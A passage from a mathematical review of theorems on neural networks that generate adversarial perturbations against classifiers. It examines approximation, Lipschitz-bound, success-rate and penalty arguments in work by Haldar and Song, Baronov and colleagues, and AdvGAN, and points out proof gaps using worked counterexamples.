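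Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, point out that such theorems give no information about how large the network must be. The theorems also don't provide a way to find the weights. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for some standard training problems, a good network exists but no randomized algorithm can compute it with probability better than 1/2.

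The theorem also covers only continuous functions, and a best attack can be discontinuous even when the loss is a parabola. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, the loss after a change $\delta$ is $(x+\delta)^2$, and the budget is 0.2. The best change is $-0.2$ when $x$ is negative and $0.2$ when $x$ is positive, and both are equally good when $x$ is zero. A continuous attack with value $v$ at zero has nearly the same value at nearby points, so it misses the best change by about $|v+0.2|$ just left of zero and $|v-0.2|$ just right of it. The larger of these is at least 0.2.

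That uniform error tells us little about the strength of the attack. Leaving every input unchanged also gives a uniform error of 0.2. Compare it with a linear ramp of half-width 0.05:

$$a(x) = \begin{cases} -0.2 & x < -0.05 \\ 4x & |x| \le 0.05 \\ 0.2 & x > 0.05. \end{cases}$$

A ReLU network with two hidden units computes this ramp exactly, as $4\max(0, x+0.05) - 4\max(0, x-0.05) - 0.2$. If $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the best attack achieves an average loss of 0.573. The ramp's average loss is 0.0015 lower than that, while leaving the inputs unchanged gives an average loss 0.240 lower.

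For a ramp of half-width $h$, the average gap is $0.2h(h+0.4)/3$ and the slope in the middle is $0.2/h$. Cutting $h$ to 0.005 shrinks the gap to 0.000135 but raises the slope to 40. For any continuous attack whose slope never exceeds $s$, where $s \ge 0.2$, the gap is at least $0.002/s$. In this example, a smaller gap requires larger weights but no extra units.

Uniform approximation is still impossible when the error is measured in loss instead of distance. If a continuous attack equals zero at some input $c$, the loss there is $c^2$, which is at least 0.04 below the best attack's loss of $(|c|+0.2)^2$. If the attack is never zero, it pushes every input in the same direction, and its loss is at least 0.44 below the best attack's at one end of the interval. GENADA's convergence theorem assumes uniform approximation of the best attack, so it would not apply here.

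Some jumps cause no error because no data lie near them. In the made-up classifier from the beginning, the best change jumps between label 0 and label 1, but no labels lie in between. The formula $(0.1 - 0.2y,\; 0.2y - 0.1)$ is continuous in $y$ and gives the best change at both labels. Likewise, if no inputs fell between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ in the parabola example, the ramp would match the best attack on all the data.

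### Leaving out a small set of inputs

Lusin's theorem extends this idea to every measurable attack. For any measurable function $a$ and any $\alpha > 0$, there is a compact set $K$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ such that $a$ is continuous when restricted to $K$. In the parabola example, $K$ can be $[-1,-h] \cup [h,1]$, which leaves out a set of probability $h$. The attack is constant on each of the two intervals, so its restriction to $K$ is continuous.

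Tietze's extension theorem extends the restricted attack to a continuous function on all inputs that still respects the budget. The universal approximation theorem then gives a network within $\alpha$ of that function. Clipping the network's output to a max-norm budget cannot increase the error, because the function already respects the budget. The clipped network therefore differs from $a$ by at most $\alpha$, except on a set of inputs with probability at most $\alpha$.

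Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any Borel measurable function to any desired accuracy, given enough hidden units. Their activation functions are squashing functions, which rise from 0 to 1. ReLU is not a squashing function, but the difference of two ReLUs, $\max(0,u) - \max(0,u-1)$, is, so the result also holds for ReLU networks with twice as many units.

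If the loss is continuous and the set of inputs is compact, the average gap goes to zero as $\alpha$ does. The approximation error of an attack network that takes both the input and the label can therefore be made arbitrarily small by making the network large enough. But this argument doesn't give the rate at which the error shrinks as the network grows, because $K$ can consist of a huge number of separate pieces, and the network may need units for all of them.

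### How smooth the flow attack is

To get a rate, Haldar and Song study how smooth their gradient-flow attack is. They divide the input space into basins, each containing all the starting points from which the flow would end at the same critical point if there were no budget. Their Lemma 2.2 states that if the loss gradient has $k$ continuous derivatives inside the basins, then so does the attack. Jumps could then occur only at the boundaries of basins.

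The proof splits each path at the moment it reaches the edge of the budget. Over a fixed length of time, the solution of a smooth differential equation depends smoothly on its starting point. However, the time a path takes to reach the edge also depends on the starting point, and it can become infinite.

Consider the loss $1 - (x-0.5)^2$ on the unit interval with a budget of 0.2. The only critical point is the peak at 0.5, so the whole interval is one basin. From a distance $\rho$ to the peak, the flow uses up its budget at time $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{\rho}{\rho - 0.2}$ if $\rho$ exceeds 0.2, and otherwise approaches the peak without ever using it up. The size of the change is therefore

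$$\min(0.2,\; |x - 0.5|).$$

The attack has kinks at $x = 0.3$ and $x = 0.7$, where its slope switches between 0 and $-1$. But the loss has derivatives of every order, so Haldar and Song's lemma would imply that the attack is infinitely smooth there. The flow attack is also the best attack in this example, so the kinks don't come from a poor choice of attack.

With two inputs, the attack can even jump in the middle of a basin. Write $u = x_1$ and $v = x_2 - 0.5$, and let the loss be

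$$F = v^2(0.5 - u) - (u - 0.9)^2 - 2v^4$$

plus a constant. Its only critical point is a non-degenerate peak at $u = 0.9$, $v = 0$, and the flow from every point of the unit square ends there. With a max-norm budget of 0.1 and a start at $u = 0.1$, the first coordinate soon reaches 0.2 and stops. If $v$ started slightly above zero, it keeps rising until it has used its budget too, and if it started slightly below, it falls by the same amount. So the second entry of the attack jumps from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ across the line $v = 0$, although the line lies inside the basin. Without a budget, the two paths would have come back together at the peak.

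The jump shrinks and ends at $u = 0.4$. When $u$ is between 0.36 and 0.4 and $v$ starts just above zero, $v$ comes to rest at $\tfrac12\sqrt{0.4 - u}$. The slope of this expression has magnitude 1.25 at $u = 0.36$ and 25 at $u = 0.3999$, and it grows without bound as $u$ approaches 0.4.

Unbounded slopes are a problem for Haldar and Song's next step, which uses Hölder smoothness. A function has Hölder smoothness $\omega$ if it has bounded derivatives up to order $m$, the largest integer below $\omega$, and if its derivatives of order $m$ differ between two points by at most a fixed multiple of the distance raised to the power $\omega - m$. Smoothness 1 means that the function is Lipschitz continuous, and smoothness 2 means that its gradient is too. A piecewise Hölder function has this smoothness inside each of several regions and may jump between them. Haldar and Song infer piecewise Hölder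 smoothness from the derivatives inside the basins, on the grounds that the input space is compact. But the interiors of the basins are not compact, and derivatives may grow without bound toward the edge. The square root, for example, has smoothness of only 1/2 at zero because its slope is unbounded there.

Extra pieces can handle the kink and the jump, since the definition of a piecewise Hölder function doesn't require the pieces to be basins. The first example can be cut at 0.3 and 0.7, and the second along the line $v = 0$. The square root still limits the smoothness to 1/2, but this roughness has little effect on the loss. At $u = 0.3999$ and $v = 0$, leaving the second coordinate unchanged gives a loss that differs from the best attack's by only about $1.25 \times 10^{-9}$. Uniform approximation of the attack function can thus be a much stricter requirement than a small amortization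 gap.

The definition also needs a limit on how complicated the pieces may be. As written, it allows any partition of the inputs, even one into single points, which would make every function piecewise Hölder. It is enough to require that there are finitely many pieces and that about $r^{-(D-1)}$ cubes of side $r$ can cover all their boundaries, where $D$ is the number of input coordinates.

### A network made of local polynomials

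Theorem 3.1 applies to any piecewise Hölder attack, so it doesn't depend on the flow. The size of the network depends on the Minkowski dimension $d$ of the data's support, which is roughly the set where data can occur. A set has dimension $d$ if covering it takes about $r^{-d}$ cubes of side $r$ when $r$ is small. A smooth curve has dimension 1 in any space. The definition also covers rough sets such as the Koch curve, a fractal in the plane with dimension $\log 4/\log 3 \approx 1.26$.

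For an attack $a$ with smoothness $\omega$ in its roughest output coordinate, Haldar and Song state that some ReLU network $N$ of fixed depth, with width and number of nonzero weights of order $\alpha^{-d/\omega}$, satisfies

$$\|N(x) - a(x)\|_\infty \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in the support outside } \nu, \qquad P(\nu) = O(\alpha^{1/\omega}).$$

Here $\nu$ is an excluded set of inputs near the jumps, and $O(\cdot)$ means at most a fixed multiple of the quantity in parentheses. The largest weight may grow as a power of $1/\alpha$, much as the ramp's slope did.

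The proof adapts one by Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, for Hölder functions without jumps. It builds the network as follows:

1. Cover the inputs with cubes of side $r$, and set aside the cubes that touch a boundary between pieces.
2. In each remaining cube, replace the attack with its Taylor polynomial around the center. The error is at most a multiple of $r^\omega$, so $r$ has to be about $\alpha^{1/\omega}$.
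3. Give each polynomial its own small ReLU network, whose output follows the polynomial inside the cube and falls to zero within a distance of $r/2$ outside it.
4. Sort the cubes into at most $5^D$ groups so that cubes in the same group are at least $r$ apart and their outputs don't overlap. Add the outputs within each group and take the largest sum over all groups.

The last step works only for positive functions, so Haldar and Song first add a constant to the attack and subtract it at the end. There are about $r^{-d}$ cubes, each with its own small network, so the total width is about $\alpha^{-d/\omega}$. Computing polynomials requires multiplying inputs, which ReLU units cannot do exactly, but Petersen and Voigtlaender show that networks of fixed depth can approximate products without becoming too large.

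Haldar and Song's proof covers the whole unit cube, which takes about $r^{-D}$ small cubes instead of $r^{-d}$. The smaller exponent is justified if the proof makes two changes, both used by Nakada and Imaizumi: covering only the support of the data, and requiring $d$ to be strictly larger than the support's Minkowski dimension. The inequality must be strict because a set of dimension exactly $d$ can need slightly more than a constant multiple of $r^{-d}$ cubes.

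The small networks can also interfere with each other across a jump, because the output for a cube on one side extends up to $r/2$ beyond it and can override the correct value in a cube on the other side. Excluding every cube within distance $r$ of a boundary prevents this and enlarges the excluded set by only a constant factor.

In the middle of the excluded cubes, the finished network outputs $-(M+1)$, where $M$ is an upper bound on the size of the attack and $M+1$ is the constant that Haldar and Song subtract. This would move an input by more than the width of the unit cube. Clipping the output prevents this, and for a max-norm budget it requires only two more ReLU units per coordinate.

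Finally, the theorem covers functions of the input alone, but the best attack usually depends on the label too. With $k$ classes, it is enough to use one network per label, which makes the total size $k$ times as large. In regression the label is a continuous number, so it must be treated as another input coordinate, and Lemma 2.2 does not cover how smoothly the attack varies with it.

### Data close to a jump

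The bound on the excluded set has a more serious flaw. About $r^{-(D-1)}$ cubes touch a boundary, each with volume $r^D$, so their total volume is about $r$. Haldar and Song then bound the probability of these cubes by a multiple of their volume, which is valid if the data have a bounded density but can fail if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set.

If we add a second input to the parabola example and the loss ignores it, the best change jumps across the line $x_1 = 0$. Suppose all data lie on that line. The cubes of side 0.01 that touch the line fill at most 1% of the square $[-1,1]^2$ but contain all the data. As the cubes shrink, their total volume goes to zero while their probability remains 1.

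This case does not hurt the attacker, because on the line both changes are equally good and a constant attack is optimal. But the theorem is meant to hold for every piecewise Hölder function. One such function alternates between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ on shorter and shorter intervals of the line. All its jumps lie on the line, so the boundary has the right dimension. If the intervals shrink slowly enough, the number of jumps a network has to reproduce grows faster than any power of $1/\alpha$, so the width in the theorem is too small.

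Assuming a bounded density would restore the bound on $\nu$, but data with a density fill a set of positive volume, whose Minkowski dimension is $D$, so the benefit of a small $d$ would be lost. A better assumption is that the probability of falling within a distance $r$ of a boundary is at most a constant times $r$. This condition does not involve volume, so it can hold for data on a lower-dimensional set.

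Whether real data meet this assumption depends partly on the model under attack. In regression with squared error, the best change usually flips where the prediction is exactly right, so an accurate model puts much of the data near a jump. Suppose $x$ in the parabola example is the prediction error, uniform on $[-0.01, 0.01]$. The best attack has an average loss of 0.0420, a constant change of 0.2 reaches 0.0400, and the ramp of half-width 0.05 reaches only 0.0008. Close to the jump, both extreme changes do almost equal harm, and the ramp is weak because it passes through zero between them. A network that cannot resolve the jump therefore does better by using one of the extreme changes on both sides, and training on the average loss favors this.

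### Width and dimension

Solving the bound for the error gives Corollary 3.2, which states that if the width and the number of weights are both at least $n$, the error can be of order $n^{-\omega/d}$ outside a set with probability of order $n^{-1/d}$. If the attack has no jumps, no set is excluded.

Halving the error multiplies the width by $2^{d/\omega}$. When $d/\omega = 5$, the width grows by a factor of 32, and reducing the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times the width. If $d = 10$ and $\omega = 2$, making the network 32 times wider lowers the bound on the excluded probability by only 29%.

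Images have many more coordinates than that, but they may lie close to a set of much lower dimension. Nakada and Imaizumi used three methods to estimate this dimension for MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, which they count as 1,024 pixels each). The lowest and highest estimates would imply the following factors.

| Data | Dimension | Factor for half the error, $\omega = 1$ | Factor for half the error, $\omega = 2$ |
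|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lowest estimate | 9 | 512 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, highest estimate | 28 | 270 million | 16,000 |
| MNIST, lowest estimate | 13.1 | 8,900 | 94 |
| MNIST, highest estimate | 37 | 140 billion | 370,000 |
| MNIST, all pixels | 784 | about $10^{236}$ | about $10^{118}$ |

The estimates disagree widely, and none of them measures the Minkowski dimension directly. That dimension depends on the data's structure at arbitrarily small scales, where even faint sensor noise can fill every direction and raise the dimension to the number of pixels. The lower estimates are therefore relevant only for moderate accuracy. The constants are also enormous. Nakada and Imaizumi's bound on the number of weights contains a factor of $D^d$, which exceeds $10^{40}$ for $D = 784$ and $d = 14$. The theorem supports the claim that an accurate attack network exists, but it is no use for choosing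 the number of units.

A smaller network can be enough to handle jumps if only the average error matters. On the excluded set, the clipped network may be wrong by up to twice the budget, so Haldar and Song's construction guarantees an average error of order $n^{-1/d}$ at best, however smooth the attack is between its jumps. Petersen and Voigtlaender instead approximate the surface along which the function jumps. They start with functions that equal 1 where $x_1 + g(x_2, \dots, x_d) \ge 0$ and 0 elsewhere, for some smooth $g$. A network can approximate $g$, add $x_1$ and feed the sum into a steep ramp. An error of $t$ in $g$ shifts the surface by about $t$, which affects a strip with a volume of about $t$. Since $g$ has only $d-1$ inputs, achieving an average error of $\alpha$ takes about $\alpha^{-(d-1)/\beta}$ weights, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the surface.

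Suppose the data have a bounded density in five dimensions, the jump surfaces have smoothness 2, and the attack has smoothness 2.5 between those surfaces. Halving the average error then takes 32 times as many weights under Haldar and Song's bound, but only four times as many under Petersen and Voigtlaender's.

The exponential dependence on dimension remains, and Petersen and Voigtlaender prove that it is unavoidable for this class of functions. Some functions in the class need as many weights as the construction uses, up to a logarithmic factor, if each weight is stored in at most a constant multiple of $\log(1/\alpha)$ bits. This lower bound applies to the hardest functions in the class, and the best attack on a particular classifier may be much easier to approximate.

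One reason is that a classifier may use only part of the information in its input. If its first layer computes $k$ numbers $Ax$ from the input $x$, the loss after a change $\delta$ depends only on $Ax$, $A\delta$ and the label. $Ax$ and the label are then enough to choose the best change, unless limits on pixel values interfere. For a linear digit classifier with ten classes, $Ax$ consists of ten scores, while $x$ has 784 pixels. Petersen and Voigtlaender show that for piecewise smooth functions of $k$ smooth features, the exponent contains $k-1$ instead of $d-1$.

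## What Lipschitz and bounded-loss assumptions add

The approximation theorems bound the distance between the network's perturbation and the best one. An attacker cares about the loss, and the same error in the perturbation can lower the loss a lot or almost not at all, depending on how steep the loss is. If the loss is Lipschitz continuous and bounded, a short argument shows how far it can fall below the best perturbation's loss, given that distance. For deep classifiers, however, the known Lipschitz constants are often so large that the resulting bound guarantees nothing.

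### From an error in the change to lost strength

Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz in the change with constant $K$ and always lies in an interval of length $B$. Suppose also that the network's change is within $\eta$ of the best one, except on a set of inputs and labels with probability $p$. Outside that set, the network loses at most $K\eta$ compared with the best attack. Inside it, the network loses at most $B$. Averaging gives

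$$\mathrm{gap} \le (1-p)K\eta + pB \le K\eta + Bp.$$

In the parabola example, the ramp of half-width 0.05 equals the best attack outside the middle strip, so $\eta = 0$ and $p = 0.05$. Over all inputs the loss ranges from 0 to 1.44, which gives a bound of 0.072, or 48 times the exact gap of 0.0015. But $B$ only has to bound the loss on inputs in the strip, where it never exceeds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. With that value the bound is about 0.0031, roughly twice the exact gap.

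A Lipschitz loss also limits how much the loss can differ between permitted changes on the excluded set, without a separate bound. Two permitted changes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $2\varepsilon K$ can replace $B$ whenever it is smaller.

Haldar and Song make a Lipschitz assumption of this kind, called A1, but they measure the distance between two attacks by their largest difference at any input. In the parabola example, where $K$ is 2.4, the jump forces any continuous network to be off by at least 0.2 at some input. A1 alone therefore can't guarantee a gap below 0.48, even though leaving every input unchanged gives a gap of only 0.240. A useful bound requires treating the inputs near the jump separately, which Haldar and Song do in a further assumption, A3.

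A1 also has to hold with the same constant for every classifier in the class, because the change affects the loss through the classifier. The paper's definitions allow classes with Hölder smoothness below 1, and A1 fails for those because they contain functions with unbounded slopes.

### Why errors at the edge of the budget cost more

Write $h(\delta)$ for the loss at a fixed input and label after the change $\delta$. If $h$ is smooth with constant $L$, then for the best change $\delta^*$ and any other permitted change $\delta$,

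$$h(\delta^*) - h(\delta) \le \langle \nabla h(\delta^*),\, \delta^* - \delta\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta^* - \delta\|_2^2.$$

If the gradient at $\delta^*$ is zero, only the last term remains, and an error of $\eta$ changes the loss by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2$. This bound is much smaller than $K\eta$ when $\eta$ is small.

The gradient is usually not zero at the edge of the budget. For the linear loss $h(\delta) = g\delta$ with $g > 0$, the best change is $\varepsilon$, and a network that outputs $\varepsilon - \eta$ falls short of the maximum loss by $g\eta$. This loss is smooth with $L = 0$, so the formula $\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2$ would give a gap of zero. No fixed multiple of $\eta^2$ bounds this gap either, because $g\eta$ is larger once $\eta$ is small enough.

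Both cases can occur for a single loss. In the earlier example with the loss $1-(x-0.5)^2$ and a budget of 0.2, the best attack on $x = 0.4$ reaches the peak, and missing it by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001. The best attack on $x = 0.1$ reaches only 0.3, where the loss is still rising, so stopping 0.01 short lowers the loss by 0.0041.

In the made-up classifier from the beginning, every best attack lies at a corner of the budget. If a network outputs $(-0.09, 0.09)$ instead of $(-0.1, 0.1)$ at the input $(0.6, 0.5)$, the loss falls by 0.027, from 0.798 to 0.771. This is more than 80 times what the quadratic term $\tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2$ alone would allow. The theorem by Baronov and colleagues has only this quadratic term as its approximation term, because of a faulty step in the proof.

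Smoothness helps a little at the edge, because the bound can then use the slope at the best change instead of the steepest slope anywhere. For the corner just described, this lowers the bound from 0.050 to 0.028.

If the best change is a corner, with every entry equal to $\pm\varepsilon$, GENADA's final sign step makes each entry either exactly right or wrong by $2\varepsilon$. A single wrong sign then puts an input in the excluded set, which makes $K\eta + Bp$ a poor measure. One of the datasets that Baronov and colleagues attack has series of 144 values. If each sign were independently wrong with probability 1%, 76% of these series would have at least one wrong sign.

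Counting the wrong signs gives a better bound. If the loss changes by at most $K_1$ per unit of change in any one entry, then $j$ wrong signs lower the loss by at most $2\varepsilon K_1 j$. In the example, $j$ averages 1.44.

### How large the constants are

Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, since $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It is bounded if the logits, the raw scores that the classifier turns into probabilities, are bounded. With ten classes and logits between $-10$ and 10, the loss is largest when the true class has logit $-10$ and all others have logit 10, which gives $\ln(1 + 9e^{20})$, or about 22.2. Some finite bound $B$ on the loss is easy to justify, because a continuous classifier on a compact set of inputs always has bounded logits, and Haldar and Song include a bound on the logits in their definition of a network.

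The Lipschitz constant $K$ is harder to estimate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the standard method, which multiplies the constants of the layers. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. ReLU and tanh have constant 1. Ten linear layers with spectral norm 2 therefore give a constant of at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for the logits. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt 2$, so the estimate of $K$ for the loss is about 1,448.

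With $B = 22.2$, the term $K\eta$ exceeds $B$ as soon as $\eta$ exceeds 0.0153 in Euclidean length. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the network's output is off by 0.0003 in each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean length of the total error exceeds that threshold. This error is less than a tenth of one brightness level (0.0039) per value, but it is enough to make the bound useless.

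Choosing a bounded loss doesn't solve this. If the attacker maximizes the total probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes, then $B = 1$. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, has Lipschitz constant 1/2, correcting an earlier figure of 1, so $K$ is at most 512. But $K\eta$ then exceeds $B$ at an even smaller error, about 0.002.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the architecture. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its constant can be as large as 1 plus theirs. Ten blocks whose inner layers have constant 2 give a bound of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite constant over all possible inputs. It has one on any bounded set, which is enough for an attacker whose inputs and changes are bounded, but the available bounds grow with the size of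 the inputs and the length of the sequence.

These products can be far above the true constant. The network $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ computes $|x|$, which has constant 1, but its two layers each have norm $\sqrt 2$, so the bound is 2. Ten copies in a row still compute $|x|$, but the bound is now 1,024. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for the fact that only one of the two ReLU units is active at a time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise attributes the looseness to the product being valid for any activation function with constant 1, without using the fact that the slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1.

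Two older sets of measurements suggest how loose the product is for trained networks. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared the outputs of a digit network on pairs of test images. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed the slope at individual points.

| Network | Product bound | Largest slope or ratio found |
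|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the $\lvert x\rvert$ network | 1,024 | 1 (exact) |
| Two-input toy classifier (Khromov and Singh) | 389 | 144, from a million sampled points |
| Fully connected digit network (*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*) | 2,042 | 18.9, from pairs of images |
| ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier (Khromov and Singh) | About $10^{27}$ before training | About 40 orders of magnitude below the bound in training |

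Except for the exact one, the figures in the last column are lower bounds, so they can't be used in a guarantee. The figure from pairs of images is probably much too low for this purpose, because different digits are far apart and an attack searches for the steepest direction over a short distance. A more refined method lowered the upper bound for that network to about 800, still 42 times the largest ratio found. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) adds that even approximating it is intractable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

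One can weaken the assumption by giving each input its own constant $K(x,y)$, the steepest slope over the permitted changes to that input. The bound becomes $\eta\,\mathbb{E}K(x,y) + Bp$, and the average can be much smaller than the maximum. Attacks reduce this advantage because they move inputs toward the decision boundary, where Khromov and Singh found the steepest slopes of their toy classifier. They also found that slopes grow during training. In a network with 256 units per hidden layer, the largest slope at the training points grew 63-fold. So a constant that holds for a classifier early in training may not hold for the finished one.

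### From loss to success rate

Experiments usually report how often an attack succeeds, which corresponds to the zero-one loss. This loss is bounded by $B = 1$ but jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant $K$. If the best attack moves every input only just across the boundary, a network could imitate it almost perfectly and never succeed. A bound on the success rate therefore has to account for how far past the boundary the inputs end up.

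Let the margin $m$ be the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class. The classifier errs when $m$ is positive. If the logits have Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ in the Euclidean norm, the margin has a constant $K_m$ of at most $\sqrt 2\,\Lambda$. Let $m^*$ be the margin under the attack that the network imitates. A network within $\eta$ of that attack reaches a margin of at least $m^* - K_m\eta$, so it can fail where the imitated attack succeeds only if $m^*$ is small or the input is in the excluded set:

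$$S^* - S_\theta \le P(0 < m^* \le K_m\eta) + p,$$

where $S^*$ and $S_\theta$ are the two success rates.

For the made-up classifier, $K_m = 5$ in the max norm. Suppose inputs with label 1 have scores spread evenly between 0 and 2. The best attack lowers each score by 0.5 and succeeds on 25% of these inputs. A network that falls short of the best attack by 0.01 in both coordinates lowers each score by 0.45 and succeeds on 22.5%. The bound gives exactly this difference of 2.5 percentage points.

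With two classes and cross-entropy, where an error means a loss above $\ln 2$, one can also start from the amortization gap and do without $K$. The network's shortfall at each input is never negative and averages to the gap, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $\gamma$ with probability at most $\mathrm{gap}/\gamma$. If $\ell^*$ is the loss under the best attack, then for every $\gamma > 0$,

$$S^* - S_\theta \le P(\ln 2 < \ell^* \le \ln 2 + \gamma) + \frac{\mathrm{gap}}{\gamma}.$$

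If $\ell^*$ has a density of at most $q$ just above $\ln 2$, the best choice of $\gamma$ bounds the drop in success rate by $2\sqrt{q \cdot \mathrm{gap}}$. With $q = 0.25$ and a gap of 0.01, the network could lose up to 10 percentage points of success. Halving this bound requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size.

With three or more classes, the attack with the highest cross-entropy may not be the most successful one. Suppose there are three classes, and one change to the input puts both wrong logits 0.01 below the true class's logit, while another puts one wrong logit 0.1 above it and the other 5 below. The first change has the higher loss, 1.09 compared with 0.75, but only the second causes an error. A network could therefore have no amortization gap and still succeed less often than possible. The margin bound remains valid, but it compares the network with the attack the network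 imitates, which may not have the highest success rate.

Baronov and colleagues report a fooling rate, which counts changed predictions instead of errors. The margin argument also applies to the fooling rate if one measures the margin against the classifier's original prediction rather than the true label.

### When a penalty replaces the budget

Xiao and colleagues train AdvGAN's generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$, a network that estimates the probability that an image is real. Their objective is

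$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln D(x) + \ln(1 - D(x+G(x)))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\max\big(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when the attack works, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the other two terms. The last term is a hinge penalty, which is zero for changes up to length $c$ and grows in proportion to any excess. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), which describes a later variant, says this penalty keeps altered images close to the originals, but whether it does depends on $\beta$.

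Leave out the discriminator for now, and let the attacker maximize $h(\delta) - \beta\max(0, \|\delta\|_2 - c)$ at each input, where $h$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ for changes of any size. Take a change $\delta$ longer than $c$ and shrink it to length $c$, keeping its direction. The shrunken change $\bar\delta$ is $\|\delta\|_2 - c$ away from $\delta$, so

$$h(\delta) - \beta(\|\delta\|_2 - c) \le h(\bar\delta) - (\beta - K)(\|\delta\|_2 - c).$$

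If $\beta > K$, the right side is smaller than $h(\bar\delta)$, so shrinking the change always improves the objective. Every optimal change then respects the budget and is also a best attack under a strict budget of $c$. A penalty with this property is called exact. Haldar and Song argue only that the coefficient should be large, using a multiplier that goes to infinity, but a finite value is enough under the Lipschitz condition.

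The hinge shape is essential because, with a squared penalty $\beta(\delta - c)^2$ on the excess and the linear loss $g\delta$, the best change is $c + g/(2\beta)$, which exceeds the budget $c$ for every $\beta$.

Exactness can also fail when the attacker is a network of limited flexibility. Suppose the network computes $\theta x$ with one weight $\theta$, the loss is $\delta$ itself (so $K = 1$), and the budget is $c = 1$. The input is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. For $\beta = 1.5$ the best weight is 1, which changes the input 2 by 2, twice the budget, because the gain on the common input outweighs the penalty on the rare one. The network stays within the budget on both inputs only when $\beta$ exceeds 5.5. A network that can rescale its own output doesn't have this problem, but it could enforce the budget without a penalty.

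No one knows $K$ for a deep classifier, so no one can tell whether a given $\beta$ is large enough. Setting $\beta$ above the product bound would be safe in theory, but any overshoot would then far outweigh the rest of the training signal. The penalty also limits Euclidean length, whereas Xiao and colleagues evaluated their attacks in 2018 under max-norm limits, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4. A penalty that permits this also permits a much larger change to a single pixel, unless another step limits it.

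### Is AdvGAN a special case?

Haldar and Song claim that AdvGAN is a special case of their framework, which would extend their theoretical results to it. They absorb the discriminator into the loss by using the best discriminator for the current generator. But in their framework the loss depends on one altered input and its label, whereas the best discriminator depends on everything the generator produces. If $r(u)$ and $g(u)$ are the probabilities of image $u$ among the real and the altered images, the best discriminator is

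$$D^*(u) = \frac{r(u)}{r(u) + g(u)}.$$

Changing the attack on one image changes $g$, and with it the score of other images.

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B, equally common and with different labels. The budget lets the attacker turn either into the other, which raises the classifier's loss on the altered image by 0.4. Set $\alpha = 1$. If the attacker alters only A, the average loss rises by 0.2, but every image is now B, and the discriminator term adds a penalty of 0.43. If the attacker swaps the two, the average loss rises by 0.4, and the discriminator term adds no penalty because the altered images have the same distribution as the real ones. Altering A therefore helps the attacker if B is also altered and hurts otherwise. This means the problem has no pointwise best attack, so the theorems about approximating one don't apply.

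The discriminator term also violates A1. Because a training set is finite, the generator can shift every image by a tiny amount so that no altered image equals a real one. An unrestricted discriminator can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, and its term jumps from $-1.386$ to 0 however small the shift is. In practice, the discriminator is a limited network that can't make such fine distinctions, so its term changes continuously, though possibly steeply.

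If the discriminator is held fixed, its term depends on one altered image at a time, so the generator's problem fits the framework. This describes a single stage of training, after which the discriminator changes and the best attack changes with it. AdvGAN also fits if the discriminator is removed, provided that the penalty is exact. Xiao and colleagues tried that version on handwritten digits, and its success rate was 91.1%, compared with 98.3% for the full method.

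That result is surprising at first, because under an exact penalty an extra term in the objective cannot improve the best attainable value of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The improvement may come from easier training, better performance on new images or the mismatch between the norms. Haldar and Song's approximation theorem covers none of these, so it can't explain AdvGAN's success, although they suggest their theory does.

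They also equate AdvGAN's procedure for black-box attacks with their game between an attacker and a defending classifier. In AdvGAN's procedure, the second player is a substitute model trained to copy the real classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. If the real classifier labels an altered image of a dog "cat", the substitute is trained to label it "cat" too, while a defender would have to label it "dog".

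## Convergence when the classifier is fixed

When the classifier's weights are frozen and there is no discriminator, training an attack network means maximizing one function, the average loss $J(\theta)$, over the network's weights $\theta$. Standard theory guarantees that gradient ascent reaches weights where the gradient of $J$ is small, but such weights can still produce a weak attack. GENADA's convergence theorem assumes the PL condition to show that a small gradient implies a strong attack. In the form that Baronov and colleagues assume, that condition is impossible for cross-entropy unless training cannot increase $J$. Wide networks satisfy local versions of the condition, but the proofs are for squared error, which only GENADA's distilled variant minimizes.

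### What gradient ascent guarantees

Suppose $J$ is smooth with constant $\beta$ and never exceeds $J_{\max}$. Gradient ascent with step size $1/\beta$ moves the weights from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla J(\theta_k)$. Smoothness limits how far $J$ can fall below its straight-line prediction, so

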